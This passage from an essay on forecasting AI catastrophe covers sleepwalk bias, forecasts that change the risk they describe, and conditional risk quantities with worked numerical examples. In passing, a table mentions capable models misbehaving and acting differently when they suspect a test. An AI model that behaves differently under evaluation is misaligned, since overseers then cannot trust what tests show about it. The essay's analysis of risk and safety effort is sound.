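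The incidents of summer 2026 were far smaller than anything Carlsmith and Soares discussed, but they still prompted investigations and more safety work at the companies involved. This counts against the prediction that researchers would barely change. It is weaker evidence about whether they would change enough, since nobody had to permanently give up a profitable product.

### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016, Stefan Schubert named the general form of the counter-charge "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples included Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and forecasts that the world would run out of resources. Matthew Barnett applies the same idea to AI when he complains about stories with an "inattentive humanity".

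Schubert suggested two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, so forecasters who lack time or imagination leave the reaction out. The second is that people confuse predictions, which state what the speaker expects, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts. For example, an engineer who says "This dam will fail" may be predicting the failure or may be warning people in the hope that they will prevent it.

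The confusion can be useful to the speaker. Everyone knows that people will respond to a serious danger, so a warning about what would happen if they didn't is easy to ignore. An unconditional prediction of disaster gets more attention. Schubert thought this might be why people make such predictions, which then turn out too pessimistic if they prompt people to act.

Readers of his essay doubted that the historical record supports him. One cited the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters", which holds that people always find a way to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Adams's examples were famine from overpopulation, nuclear war, the end of oil and American government debt. Others offered counterexamples, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and the destruction of Native American peoples. They also questioned the successes. The peaceful end of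 the Cold War surprised almost everyone, so it is a poor example of people seeing a disaster coming and dealing with it.

Lists of averted disasters mislead in two ways. They can include dangers that were never real, and they leave out the disasters that happened. Suppose that out of 100 warnings, 40 are false alarms, 30 concern real dangers that people avert, and 30 concern real dangers that cause disasters. Someone who collects all the disasters that didn't happen will have 70 examples of apparent success, although people averted only half of the real dangers. No such list could ever include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

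Schubert accepted that people sometimes sleepwalk into disasters. He claimed that observers expect this more often than it happens, and that they don't distinguish enough between cases where it's likely and cases where it isn't. He considered this one reason to worry less about existential risk, though stronger reasons might outweigh it. He also allowed that people who study such risks for a living may have already corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected.

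A proper test would need old forecasts of what people would do, as well as forecasts of disasters. The few available for AI were wrong in different directions. Stephen McAleese's 2022 model implied fewer technical safety researchers by 2025 than he later found, which fits sleepwalk bias. But anyone who believed OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for alignment expected too much.

### Forecasts that change the risk

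A forecast of AI catastrophe can also change the risk it describes. If an alarming forecast persuades people to act, it helps bring the risk below what it predicted. A reassuring forecast can raise the risk above what it predicted, because people who believe that others will solve the problem have less reason to work on it, as Adam Gleave noticed among AI researchers.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests a reason why climate scientists often sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. If they allowed for the policies that their warnings might bring about, they could weaken the concern behind those policies. This explanation seems plausible, but the essay offers no data for it, and journalists may also prefer to quote the gloomiest scientists.

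An invented example shows how the feedback works. Suppose the risk is 40% without a sufficient response and 10% with one, and that q is always twice the published forecast:

| Published forecast | Chance of a sufficient response | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 34% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 80% | 16% |

Only the forecaster who says 25% is right here. The optimist and the pessimist are both wrong, partly because people listened to them.

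A commenter under the essay pointed out that there is usually a forecast that stays accurate after people read it and react. If the actual risk changes smoothly as the published forecast changes, the two must be equal at some value, which mathematicians call a fixed point. A forecaster who understands how people will react can publish that value.

The exception is a reaction with a sudden jump. Suppose a government guarantees a sufficient response if the forecast is 20% or more, and does nothing otherwise. Any forecast below 20% then leads to a risk of 40%, and any forecast from 20% upwards leads to a risk of 10%, so no published number can be right. The commenter thought such cases were unusual, and that's probably true for AI. Nobody knows exactly how high a forecast would have to be before a government acted, so the expected response rises gradually with the forecast.

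Even if a stable forecast exists, people may not settle on it. Suppose the public is twice as sensitive, so that q is four times the published forecast, up to a maximum of 100%. A forecast of 10% then leads to a risk of 28%. If forecasters publish 28% the next year, everyone responds and the risk falls to 10%, so they publish 10% again. The stable value is about 18%, but forecasters who simply report the latest risk never reach it. This resembles the cycle of panic and neglect that many biosecurity specialists expected.

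No single forecast has nearly this much influence on AI, and most people will never hear of any AI forecast. The effect matters more for small groups who follow forecasts closely, such as the funders who decide how fast safety research grows. A forecaster talking to them might be tempted to choose a number to influence them. But once readers suspect this, they will discount alarming numbers, including those that forecasters sincerely believe.

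Schubert warned that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating, and that it would be dangerous to cut back on reducing existential risk because of sleepwalk bias. A forecaster can accept this and still publish an honest estimate. An AI catastrophe can be unlikely and still worth working hard to prevent, particularly if it is unlikely only because people will do that work.

### What a transparent forecast would report

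Conditional forecasts avoid most of these problems. A forecaster can give r0 as a warning and R as a prediction, and readers can see how much of the difference depends on what they do. Publishing r0 doesn't make it wrong, because r0 is already conditional on what people do. Their reactions change only q and R.

To be useful, each quantity needs a definition and some evidence:

| Quantity | What the forecaster should specify | Evidence that bears on it |
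|---|---|---|
| r0 | What stays fixed: the number of safety staff, their share of all AI researchers, or the budget. Whether commercial work on reliability still grows | How often capable models misbehave, and how well present methods work when a model doesn't suspect a test |
| r1 | How much effort counts as enough, on which problems, and by when | Whether methods carry over to stronger models, how much of the work is serial, and whether developers adopt the results |
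| q | The chance of reaching that level by that date, and whose effort counts | Trends in people, money and computing power, and what companies did when safety was expensive |

A forecaster's best guesses might be 40% for r0, 10% for r1 and 50% for q, which give an R of 25%. Publishing a range for each shows how much each one contributes to the uncertainty in R. A range of 30% to 50% for r0 gives an R between 20% and 30%, and a range of 5% to 20% for r1 gives an R between 22.5% and 30%. Raising q from 30% to 70% lowers R from 31% to 19%, a slightly larger change than either of the others produces. A reader who thinks the forecaster is naive about AI companies can use a lower q without rejecting the technical judgements.

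Estimating R directly and comparing it with the calculated figure would also help. The forecasting company Good Judgment did this when it asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to review Carlsmith's report. Its survey asked whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different answer from estimating the whole risk at once, and if so, whether it was higher or lower. A large gap would suggest that they had misjudged one of the premises, left out a route to catastrophe, or ignored the links between the premises.

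The value of q is the hardest to defend but probably the easiest to check, because people will see how much effort goes into alignment long before they know whether it was enough to prevent a catastrophe. McAleese could check his 2022 forecast after three years because he had given a specific number of researchers and a range of dates. A forecaster who expects companies to devote more computing power to alignment could make that forecast checkable too by naming a share of the total and a year.
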